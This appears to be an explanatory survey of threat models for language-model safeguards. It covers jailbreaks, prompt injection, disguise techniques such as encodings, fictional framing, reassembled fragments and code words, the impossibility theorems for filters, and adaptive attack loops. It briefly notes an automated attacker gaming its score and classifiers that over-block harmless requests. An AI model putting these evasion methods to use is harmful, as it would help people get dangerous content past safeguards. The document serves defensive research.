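# Threat models for deployed language models: attackers who adapt and disguise their inputs

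## What a threat model for a language model service specifies

A threat model describes the attacker a defence has to withstand by stating the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Security engineers write one before they judge a system, because no system is secure against everyone. For example, a login page that locks after five wrong guesses will stop a stranger at the keyboard, but not a thief who has copied the password database and can keep guessing on another machine.

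Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need threat models because some users seek help that the companies running the models try to prevent them from giving, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer networks. A safeguard is any measure that stops a deployed model from giving that help. A claim that a safeguard blocks 99% of attacks means little without knowing who the attackers were and how many tries each one had.

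### From account to log

A novice with no laboratory training might ask a chatbot for help growing a dangerous pathogen. Several layers of safeguards stand between the novice's question and a useful answer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical service that has most of the usual layers.

The path begins with an account. The service can demand proof of identity, so that a banned user cannot simply return under a new name. Companies also use accounts to decide which models and safeguards each user gets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that accounts the company rates as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as one model with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour).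 Anthropic offers Mythos to a small group of vetted partners and gives the public Fable, which has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

The input check comes next. It is usually a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, here harmful and harmless. In Clymer and colleagues' design, it rejects a harmful request at once and records the incident. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers instead send the request to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

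A request that gets through reaches the model, which has its own safeguards. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that look harmful. It works well on blunt requests, but *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) points out that it treats each prompt as either safe or unsafe, so it can fail when a user hides their intent behind an innocent-looking question. The paper proposes training the model on whether its answer is safe to give, regardless of how the question looks. A plausible cover story then helps the novice less, because a detailed protocol is dangerous under any story.

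An output check then inspects the answer, often together with the question. Some systems start checking while the model is still writing. In GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, activation classifiers monitor the model's internal values as it computes. If those values suggest harmful content, the service pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to block it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). SC Media, a security trade publication, describes a similar two-stage arrangement in Fable 5.

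The last layer is the log. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic uses, in which the service adds a short instruction after each answer asking Claude to assess the conversation for misuse. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't include misuse that both miss.

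After reviewing the log, a provider can suspend or ban the account or report the case to the police, but it cannot take back an answer the user has already read. These measures help more when the attacker needs many answers. For biology, OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about a single response that gets past one layer of safeguards.

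All of this needs maintenance. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that pays for reports of new attacks and retrains its classifiers every 24 hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* treats maintenance as a kind of safeguard, separate from those that restrict who can use the system and those that limit what it will do for users.

### The user as attacker, and the stranger as attacker

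The novice attacks the service as its user. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give its user help that its safeguards should block. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of a third party, who plants instructions in text that the model will read while working for the user, such as a web page or an email, and hopes that the model will follow them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose intent the attack defeats. A jailbreak defeats the intent of the model's designer, usually to get content that is dangerous to the public. A prompt injection harms the user by acting against their intent, for example by stealing private data, deleting files or sending emails in their name.

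The difference between these attackers affects which layers of defense are useful. Identity checks and bans can deter the novice, who has an account to lose, but they don't affect an attacker who poisons a web page, because the account on record belongs to the victim. The input check also misses this attack if it reads only what the user typed, because the malicious text arrives later, during the task.

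OpenAI distinguishes "direct" prompt injection, in which users themselves try to override the developer's instructions, from the planted kind, which it calls "indirect". Nasr and colleagues use the term "prompt injection" only for the indirect kind.

### The fields of a threat model

The AI Security Institute asks developers to state which threat actors a safeguard is meant to counter and what they are assuming. In practice this takes about six entries, and the example of the novice can illustrate each one.

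**Goal.** The novice wants instructions that work. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines this goal in measurable terms. The attacker takes a harmful request P that the model M would normally refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends T(P) to the model, which gives the answer Y = M(T(P)). The attack succeeds if Judge(Y, P) is true, where Judge is a procedure that decides whether the answer fulfils the original request. The judge has to see P rather than T(P), because the disguised version may no longer resemble what the attacker wants.

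That judge can define success in different ways. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) counts an answer as a success if its judge labels it harmful or even partly harmful. Clymer and colleagues grade answers from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same model without safeguards. An answer that gives half a protocol but omits the hard step would be a full success on the first measure and get a middling score on the second. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that many automated judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, and that people without expertise can't reliably tell whether dangerous instructions would work either. Output can also count as harmful without helping the user at all, as when the model repeats a harmful text that the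 user pasted in.

The standard measure, the attack success rate, is the share of attempted harmful goals that an attack achieves under stated conditions. Those conditions include the judge, so rates from different judges are not comparable.

**Knowledge.** A threat model specifies what the attacker knows about the defence, including whether there is a classifier, what it detects, and what the model's hidden instructions contain. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* assumes an attacker who sees neither the hidden instructions nor the training data. A novice probably starts with the same limits but can learn more from what others publish about the defence.

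**Access.** Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- White-box access: the attacker has the model's weights, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. A program can then search for a working attack by following the gradient, although for text this remains unreliable.
- Black-box access with scores: the attacker can send any input but sees nothing inside the model. Each answer comes with the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words, so the attacker can tell whether a refusal was a close call.
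- Black-box access with text only: the attacker sees the final answer and nothing else.

The novice, typing into a chat window, has only text access to the model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* calls this the realistic setting for commercial models and also for open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) when a company serves them over the internet. In the open-weight case, that seems to underestimate the attacker, who can download the same weights, develop an attack with white-box access, and then use it on the public service. The attacker can also run the model privately, which avoids the service's account checks and classifiers.

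**Feedback.** A threat model also specifies whether attackers can use what their access lets them learn from one attempt to change the next. A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attacker changes method in response to the particular defence. The novice's attack is static if they copy a prompt from a forum, send it once and give up. If they notice that a question about equipment went through but one about quantities did not, and rephrase accordingly, they are adapting.

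The service can hide which layer blocked a request. For the tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead showed outside testers the blocking decisions at different stages. This access, often called grey-box access, let them look for weak points far more systematically than a customer could.

**Budget.** A threat model specifies how much time, money and computing power attackers have, and how many accounts and attempts. Clymer and colleagues give their novice less than $30,000 and define a serious attempt as one that lasts more than two weeks. A success rate is incomplete without the number of attempts, so OpenAI also reports a stricter score in which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

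**Constraints** are the moves that the threat model forbids. In earlier research on attacks against image classifiers, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The limit made sense because a picture of a cat still had to look like a cat after the attack. If the attacker replaced the cat with a dog, the classifier would be right to answer "dog". Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks have no equivalent limit. A service should never give out a weapon recipe, whatever the input, so there is no reason to allow only small changes to the input. Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker send any text. The remaining limits are choices of scope. For example, Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who retrain the model or write the opening words of its answer.

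### Why assume that the attacker knows the design

When specifying the attacker's knowledge, security engineers customarily assume that the attacker knows the system's design. This is the modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a military cipher stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of the whole system except the key.

A defence should not depend on keeping its design secret, because designs leak through captured equipment, former employees and patient reverse engineering. Replacing a leaked design is slow and expensive, while replacing a leaked key takes minutes. Secrecy also makes test results less reliable. If a defence holds up only because the testers did not know how it worked, the result depends on their ignorance, and nobody can say how long real attackers will stay ignorant. Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs in arguing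 that an evaluation should reflect the strength of the defence and not the limitations of whoever happened to attack it.

The principle also applies to language models, except that nothing in a chatbot's safeguards works quite like a key. The closest candidates are the exact weights and thresholds of the classifiers. Unlike a good cipher, which reveals nothing useful about its key to someone who watches it run, a classifier reveals something about its weights and thresholds every time it blocks one request and passes another. Anyone with an account can collect those decisions.

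Kerckhoffs's principle does not forbid secrecy, which can still delay attackers. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its safeguards report for GPT-6 Astra and withholds details that attackers could use. Much of its internal testing, though, gave testers the company's safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers), neither of which an outsider can see. This is a sensible way to apply the principle, because the design stays private but is judged as if it were public. These tests found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI says it added mitigations for them.

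### Adequacy, stated formally

The fields together pick out a class of permitted attackers, A. Each member a is a complete strategy, including how it reacts to refusals and how it spends its budget. Let p(a, D) be the probability that a achieves a harmful goal against defence D, as the chosen judge decides. The risk of the defence is the highest success probability that any attacker in the class can reach:

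Risk(D, A) = the maximum of p(a, D) over all a in A

(Strictly it is the supremum, since an infinite class may approach a value that no member attains.) The defence is adequate if it meets two conditions:

Risk(D, A) < τ and Cost(D) ≤ c

Here τ is the tolerated risk, and c is the largest burden on ordinary users that the service will accept.

The definition uses the maximum rather than the average because attackers choose their strategies. If 99 strategies fail and one works, an adaptive attacker switches to the one that works and may tell others about it.

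The threat model includes a condition on lost usefulness because, as Rando and colleagues note, a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless. Real services do refuse some harmless requests. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. For cybersecurity, it describes a deliberate "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. When it redeployed the model, its new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests than before.

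OpenAI's system card reports a rare measurement of both sides of the trade-off. The nonprofit SecureBio tested whether models refused dangerous biology requests and answered benign ones. GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that it should have refused, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. Whether Astra's safeguards are better depends on c, which is a judgement about how much it matters when a biologist's benign request is blocked.

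Two simple facts follow from the definition. One is that enlarging the class of attackers can never lower the risk. If A is contained in a larger class B, then

Risk(D, A) ≤ Risk(D, B)

because the best attack in A is still available in B, and B may hold a better one. Give the novice more money, a copy of the design or a friend who has done this before, and the defence can only look worse. It also means that a defence which is adequate against B is adequate against A at the same τ. This is the logic of giving testers inside knowledge: if people who can do everything an outsider can do, and more, still fail, then outsiders should fail as well.

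Testing against a stronger attacker covers a weaker one only if the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can. Labels such as "white-box" can mislead, because a researcher who has the weights but runs only one automated search program has not tested what a patient human could do through a chat window. According to Nasr and colleagues, expert humans still routinely find attacks where the automated methods fail.

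The other fact concerns testing. Suppose that a developer tries a fixed list of attacks, S, all of which belong to A. Then the highest success probability on the list is a lower bound on the risk:

the maximum of p(a, D) over all a in S ≤ Risk(D, A)

Many papers report the average over the list, which can only be lower still. So a high score on a fixed list proves that the defence is weak, but a low score is little evidence that it is strong. Sampling error makes a low score even less informative. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* ran 50 trials for each pairing of a model with an attack family. Zero successes in 50 independent trials would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of almost 6%.

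OpenAI's own static test illustrates why failing a fixed set of attacks is stronger evidence than passing one. The company had automated attackers write prompts to jailbreak its earlier models, then ran the fixed set on each model without the production classifiers. On high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the attacks and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. Sol's result is enough to show that the model is easy to jailbreak, while Astra's shows only that it resists attacks built to beat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, which strengthens the result, but none came from an attacker that was adapting to Astra. Such adaptation can make a large difference. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates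 near zero.

Clymer and colleagues try to estimate an upper bound on the risk. They ask for a red team (people the developer pays to attack its own system) whose members are on average more competent than the novices in the threat model, have comparable resources, and have a good reason to try hard. If the red team meets these conditions, its results should overstate what novices can do. But whether it meets them is an assumption about people that testing the defence cannot confirm.

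Whether a service counts as secure then depends on how large A is, and researchers disagree about how large it should be. Nasr and colleagues want it to include the strongest possible attacker, who knows the design and has no artificial limit on computing. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day is not secure in the cryptographers' sense. But if A includes attackers this strong, every useful service may count as insecure. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks, methods that work across many prohibited requests, will likely exist for any model based on deep learning, and it aims only to make them slow and expensive to find. Clymer and colleagues accept a bounded attacker for a similar reason, and ask whether the effort of getting past the safeguards would deter the novice.

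A small class can leave out attacks that novices could use without inventing them. If an expert finds a jailbreak and sells it for less than $30,000, a novice can buy it, so it belongs in A. Clymer and colleagues account for this by having their hypothetical developer buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. How much A must expand therefore depends on how attackers learn, what their attacks cost and how quickly a working method spreads from the people who can find one to the people who would use it.

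## How requests and answers are disguised

After a refusal, the novice can disguise the same request and try again. This technique, called obfuscation, hides the meaning of a request or an answer from a safeguard while leaving the model able to interpret it.

Obfuscation works only when the model understands a disguised request and the safeguard fails to read it or act on it. The attacker gets no useful answer if the model can't read the disguise either, and the service refuses as it would have refused the plain request if the safeguard catches it. A more capable model understands more disguises, which gives attackers more options unless the safeguard also catches more of them.

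In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), none of the open-weight models tested could decode a simple letter-substitution cipher, which made the attack useless. Llama 3.1 8B also could not decode Base64, a standard way of writing any data in 64 plain characters. Two larger Qwen models could decode it, but only about a fifth of their answers scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

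A safeguard can understand less than the model because it is less capable or because it has less context. A small classifier, for example, may receive the same text as the model but be unable to decode it. Context is missing when the user and the model agree in the question that "flour" stands for a certain chemical, and an output check receives only the answer, which appears to be about flour. The first problem can be addressed by using a safeguard that interprets text as well as the model does, and the second by showing the safeguard more of the conversation. A more capable classifier won't solve the problem if the code is explained in a message it never receives, nor will a full transcript help a classifier that can't decode it.

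Safeguards sometimes recover the harmful content of a disguised request and still let it through. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, harmful requests in 19 encodings and searched the classifiers' internal values for signs that they had recovered the harmful content. When the text contained inserted invisible characters, Llama Guard both recovered the content and passed the request in about 8 of 100 cases, and WildGuard did so in about 7. Better training on verdicts could fix these failures, but not those where the classifier never recovered the content.

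Telling these failures apart is difficult. In the first analysis, Llama Guard seemed to recognise and pass 77% of the requests in one cipher, but the model it was built on could not decode that cipher. The measurement had apparently picked up surface features of the text. After stricter controls, only three or four of the 19 encodings remained measurable for each classifier. For genuine ciphers, Zhang, Feng and colleagues report that neither classifier blocked more than 2% of requests, but they cannot explain why.

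### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the idea of a gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers, and proposed two causes for the failures of refusal training.

One weakness that attackers exploit is called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For example, a harmless-looking rule about how the answer must begin can make a refusal an unlikely continuation. GPT-4 complied with 22% of harmful requests that came with such a rule, but with only 6% when the required opening was a neutral greeting.

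The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from an enormous collection of text that includes ciphers, rare languages and obscure file formats. Safety training uses far fewer examples, most in ordinary language, so it does not cover all the skills the model has learned. The model may answer a request that relies on an uncovered skill as if it had no safety training.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both now old models, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the companies' own red-teaming. Encoding the requests in Base64 worked on 34% of them for GPT-4 and 38% for Claude. It failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually did not understand the question. Combinations of simple methods reached 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude, and on both of these models every request succeeded with at least one method. Claude had apparently been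 trained against harmful role play. It almost always refused role-play prompts, even when the question inside was harmless, but this did not protect it from the other methods.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, because they would understand more disguised requests. They called for "safety-capability parity", or safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. Later papers have mostly refined this account. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) restates it in terms of the domains of language that training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests that techniques a model can block individually may succeed when combined, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training.

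Current models vary widely in how well they resist known disguises. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested flagship models for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI. They used 1,500 combinations of known techniques, including encodings and framings from a catalogue of 67, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful goals in at least one domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For Grok 4.5 they found 63 among 1,000 random combinations and 385 among 500 that an expert had designed, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro they found 18 and 231. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that a developer can block most well-known disguises, which nobody had managed in 2023. But the attacks were static, so these results are little evidence of how the two models would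 hold up against an attacker who adapts.

Part of the improvement may come from models that decode disguised instructions but decline to follow them. *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026) measured how often AI agents decode hidden instructions and carry them out. GPT-6-Sol recovered the complete instruction 94.2% of the time, but the attack succeeded only 29.5% of the time. Wei and colleagues were right that U would grow. However, the harmful instructions in this study came from planted text rather than from the user, so the figures do not apply directly to jailbreaks.

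### The classes of disguise

**Encodings and rare languages** can get a request past both refusal training and the input check. The attacker rewrites the request by a fixed rule or translates it into a language with little text online. Refusal training contains few examples of either, and a small input classifier may not be able to read them. Xu and colleagues group these attacks with others that exploit a particular weakness of a model, such as handling some languages worse than others.

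Some encodings change the characters a classifier receives but barely change how the text looks to a person. For example, they replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Classifiers differ unpredictably in how often they block requests disguised this way. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues wrote harmful requests in full-width letters, a wide form of the alphabet common in East Asian typesetting, Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 and WildGuard blocked none.

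Combining encodings does not reliably help the attacker. Timm and colleagues used at most one encoding per attack because combinations tend to produce prompts that the model cannot parse. In *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits*, a second layer of encryption raised the success rate for three of eight models and lowered it for the other five.

**Text rendered as an image** is meant to get past an input check that covers only typed text. The user sends a picture of the words to a model that accepts images, and the model reads them. Refusal training can also fail if most of its examples were typed. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) traces jailbreaks of such models to the same two causes as in *Jailbroken*. A fairly simple defence, which Timm and colleagues recommend, is for the service to extract the text from the picture and check it like any other text.

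**Fictional or professional framing** hides the purpose of a request but leaves its words readable. The novice claims to be writing a thriller or working in a vaccine laboratory. This mainly targets refusal training, because the model has also learned to help novelists and scientists. The input check has a similar problem, since a real scientist might send the same words. The framing is less likely to fool an output check or a model trained to judge whether its own answer is safe.

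A frame can achieve more when a request's harm depends more on its purpose. Timm and colleagues designed 180 of their test goals, half the total, to have little or no legitimate use under any frame. They left out requests such as how to get a gun to shoot a crowd, because removing the stated purpose leaves an ordinary question about buying a gun. Expert reviewers agreed less about the goals involving chemistry and explosives, where harmful and legitimate work overlap more.

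A more thorough kind of rewording changes the subject of a request as well as its frame. In *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) had a second language model rewrite harmful requests as genuine mathematical problems. For comparison, they also used mechanical rules to add mathematical notation while keeping the original words. Averaged over the four models tested with both methods, the rewritten requests succeeded 56% of the time, the mechanical ones 11% and the plain requests 8%. The rewriting therefore accounted for nearly all of the increase. GPT-5 resisted better than the older models, but the success rate against it still rose from 2.5% to between 13% and 32%, depending on the branch of mathematics. A judge model labelled each answer only as a jailbreak or a refusal, so these rates do not measure how useful the answers were.

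**Fragments that the model reassembles** are used to get a harmful request past the input check. The user scatters pieces of the request through a long, innocent text, such as computer code, and asks the model to put them together. No piece is harmful on its own, and the harmful sentence first appears when the model assembles it, after the input check has finished. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers got past an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers this way. Because all the pieces are in one conversation, a safeguard that follows the whole conversation can still catch the attack. This no longer holds when the user spreads the work over separate requests.

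**Answers in code words or metaphor** target the output check. The same testers had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings" or give its answer as a riddle. An output check that receives only the answer detects nothing harmful. A capable classifier can decode Base64 without the question, but it cannot work out from the answer alone which flavoring stands for which chemical.

Anthropic's remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request that produced it, making the code words much easier to recognise. The classifier also helps against fragments, because the reassembled text often resembles the ciphers that Anthropic had already trained its input classifiers to block. Both kinds of disguise also tend to make the model's answers worse, though how much worse varies widely.

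### What the theorems rule out

Better classifiers can add disguises to G one after another. Two papers ask whether any filter could cover them all.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a filter that sees only the model's output. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation g that a user describes. They also require that if a text x is forbidden, then g(x) is forbidden too, provided the user knows how to reverse g. The reason is that an encrypted recipe is still a recipe to someone with the key. Let T be the set of all texts up to some length, and P the set that the filter permits. The theorem states that P must be either empty or equal to T, so the filter has to block everything or nothing. In its simplest form the proof goes as follows:

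1. Suppose that some text s is permitted and some text y is forbidden.
2. Let g swap s and y and leave every other text alone. This transformation is reversible.
3. A user can ask the model to apply g to its answer. If the answer would have been y, the model now outputs s.
4. The filter sees s and can't tell whether it began as y. The user may know how to turn it back, so s must be forbidden, which contradicts step 1.

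The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the user would already need y, the forbidden answer, to describe the swap g in step 2. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a general method, such as encryption, that works on an unknown answer. But encryption turns a recipe into gibberish, which a filter can notice. They also acknowledge that the theorem fails for a filter that sees the question, because the question contains the instruction to apply g. Their analysis excludes methods that monitor the model's internal states.

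For inputs, the paper uses Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A prompt can contain a program, so no filter can decide for every prompt whether following it would lead to something forbidden. The paper acknowledges that, strictly, the theorem covers idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real filter can also refuse any program it cannot analyse, though this would make the model less useful to programmers.

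Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on input filters that are weaker than the model. For any program G that writes innocent prompts with enough variety, there is an adversarial program G′, about as fast as G, and a model M′ such that prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output, but no filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell them from G's prompts. Such a filter must either let the harmful prompts through or block innocent ones too.

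The proof relies on time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle is a way of locking a message quickly so that unlocking it takes a fixed number of steps, t, which extra processors cannot speed up. The classic version asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring the number r again and again, t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n. Whoever made n by multiplying two large primes can use them to take a shortcut. Everyone else has to do all the squarings. The argument then has three steps:

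1. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle, with t large enough that the model has time to solve it and the filter does not. To the filter, the locked request looks like random digits.
2. A language model chooses its words partly by chance. The attacker has G write an innocent prompt, but supplies the locked request in place of the random digits that G would normally use. To the filter, the result looks like any other prompt from G.
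3. M′ works back from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle and follows the request.

If time-lock puzzles are secure, no fast filter can recognise these prompts, because it would have to tell a locked puzzle from random digits without doing the squarings.

The assumption about speed matters most for real services. Ball and colleagues defend it by pointing out that a company with a filter as powerful as its model could use the filter as the model. They concede that M′ is contrived, since they designed it to look for hidden puzzles. The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that Claude or GPT is one. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have a record of becoming real ones, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical.

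Ball and colleagues also prove that an output filter can fail to detect harm even if it sees both the question and the answer and runs for longer than the model. In their construction, the harm in an answer is hidden in a puzzle that only an imaginary oracle, representing the outside world, can solve. This could describe an untrustworthy model that proposes a business plan with consequences nobody can foresee, but it doesn't describe the novice, because a recipe they cannot read is of no use to them.

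### What real services can check

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, found that light input filters missed disguised requests. A reasoning model used as the filter caught them, but with up to 70 times the delay. Services that seemed to check answers as well as requests resisted the attack. These results support Ball and colleagues' view that a quick check of the request is a weak defense. They also suggest that Ball and colleagues' theorem matters less to a service that does more than a quick check.

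A service can check the answer, as the exchange classifier does. It can also monitor the model's chain of thought, which Timm and colleagues recommend because it may reveal the harmful content even when the final answer is encoded. A third option is to monitor the model's internal values, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra. This monitor uses the model's own processing of the text, so it doesn't have to decode the disguise by itself. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters outside the model, and their theorems do not cover this kind of monitor.

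Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested published attacks with filters on both the input and the output, using 417 harmful requests. At least one filter could detect nearly every attack, which suggests that studies of unprotected models overstate the danger. But the results depended heavily on the filter. One attack hides the request inside a programming task and supplies the code to decode it. With Llama 3.1 8B as the model, OpenAI's moderation tool missed 76% of these attempts at both stages, Llama Guard missed 20%, and Meta's Prompt Guard missed none.

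To get the protection of every filter, a service would have to run them all and accept all their false alarms. The attacks were also designed to beat models, and most were designed without considering filters. Xin and colleagues found that some of the more advanced attacks did evade detection but succeeded less often overall.

### Disguise as a signal

A filter can sometimes detect a disguised input without decoding it. A long run of meaningless characters is unusual in a conversation, and a filter can flag it for that reason alone. Perplexity filters work this way, flagging text to which a language model assigns low probability.

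Some evidence suggests that a clumsy disguise can make a harmful request less likely to succeed. In the experiments by Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 10.7% of the plain requests but to no more than 3.1% of the same requests under any of the mechanical disguises. The model may have treated the disguises as a warning sign, or it may have failed to follow the question. GPT-4o Mini's rate rose from 12.6% for plain requests to as much as 30.2% for disguised ones.

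The two open classifiers in *Unread or Unenforced?* seem to react little to the format of encoded requests. A classifier that reacted to format would block such requests without having recovered their content. Zhang, Feng and colleagues looked for these blocks in 38 pairings of a classifier with an encoding, and in 36 of them found at most one per 100 requests. Anthropic, by contrast, trains its input classifiers to block ciphers.

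Many people have good reasons to send text that looks encoded. Programmers paste Base64 from logs and configuration files, students practise classical ciphers, and translators work with languages that barely appear in a classifier's training data. Presumably only a tiny share of the people who send such text are attackers, so a service that blocked all of it would mostly block legitimate users. Blocking rare languages would also shut out everyone who speaks them.

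Anthropic's figures suggest that a filter can flag very little traffic and still be practical. The newest system that Cunningham and colleagues describe flags 0.05% of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, and they say that an earlier version's 0.38% refusal rate limited its use in practice. A ban on encoded text would flag 0.05% of traffic by itself if one exchange in 2,000 contained any. The share is probably much higher on a service that programmers use all day.

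Some classifiers raise many false alarms even on undisguised text. WildGuard flagged 45 of 100 harmless requests in plain text, although these were difficult cases that matched the harmful requests in topic. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues disguised the harmful requests with stacked accent marks, WildGuard flagged only 25 of 100. That is fewer than its false alarms on plain text, so the 25 flags do not show that it partly succeeded.

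A service can make better use of the signal by decoding the suspicious text and checking it again, or by passing it to a slower and more capable classifier. Few users then notice when the service mistakenly flags a harmless request. These further checks also weaken the assumption behind Ball and colleagues' theorem, because a service without the resources to examine every request as thoroughly as the model does may still be able to examine the small share that looks odd that thoroughly.

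A filter for odd-looking text misses disguises that read as ordinary text. The prompts in Ball and colleagues' proof are constructed to look innocent. A thriller writer's question, a riddle and a well-formed mathematical problem also read as ordinary text, and the rewritten mathematical problems succeeded about five times as often as the mechanical disguises. The filter therefore pushes attackers towards fluent disguises, and the service has to rely on checking the answer in its context to catch them.

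## How attackers adapt to a defence

An attacker whose encoded request fails can pose as a thriller writer and ask the same question, and if that fails too, rephrase it as a riddle. Attackers learn a little about the defence from each refusal, so the defence's strength depends partly on how much they can learn from it and how often they can try.

### The adaptive loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps:

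1. Propose one or more candidate inputs.
2. Send them to the target, observe the results and score them.
3. Select the candidates with the best scores.
4. Alter those candidates, or the method that produced them, and start again.

An attacker who repeatedly generates candidate inputs and builds on the best ones needs a score that shows which of two failures came closer to success. Suppose that one candidate in a million works, and the attacker learns only whether each one worked. Almost every candidate scores zero, so the attacker can't tell which to build on and does no better than guessing. If the attacker can tell which refusals were close calls, they can build on those. Attack methods differ mainly in where they get this score.

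Gradient methods get it from inside the model. The attacker picks a text t with which a compliant answer might begin, and looks for an input x that makes this loss as small as possible:

L(x) = −log p(t | x)

Here p(t | x) is the probability that the model starts its answer with t. The loss falls slightly whenever a change to x makes compliance slightly more likely, even if the model would still refuse. An attacker can use the gradient of L to help choose which words to replace, but computing it requires white-box access. The method also works less well on text than on images, because an attacker can brighten a pixel by a tiny amount but has to replace a whole word. The best-known version, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to find 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Rando and colleagues call such searches extremely inefficient and "close to random search".

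An attacker can use reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' version, this model has no safety training, and it reads the section of the defence's paper that explains how the defence works. It sends a candidate attack, receives the response and a score, and gets five tries to improve. After 32 such sessions for each goal, training adjusts the model's weights to make tactics that scored well more likely. The method needs no gradients from the target, but for several defences the score included the probabilities that the target assigned to particular words, which many services do not reveal.

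Search methods also use a language model to write candidates, but without updating its weights. The program keeps a pool of past attempts, shows some of them to the model with their scores, and prompts it for better ones. The attacker may need only the target's text output, because a separate critic model can read it and rate from 1 to 10 how close the attempt came. Nasr and colleagues added the critic because recording only success or failure would have reduced the method to random search.

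Human testers do all four steps in their heads. They read a refusal, guess what caused it and reword the request. They need only the model's text replies, and they usually need fewer attempts than a program does.

Automated attackers can also learn to raise their score without achieving the attacker's goal, because the score only approximates that goal. StruQ, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, is meant to stop planted text from making a model print a particular phrase. Their attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating the phrase many times, since language models tend to echo repeated text. This revealed little about the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

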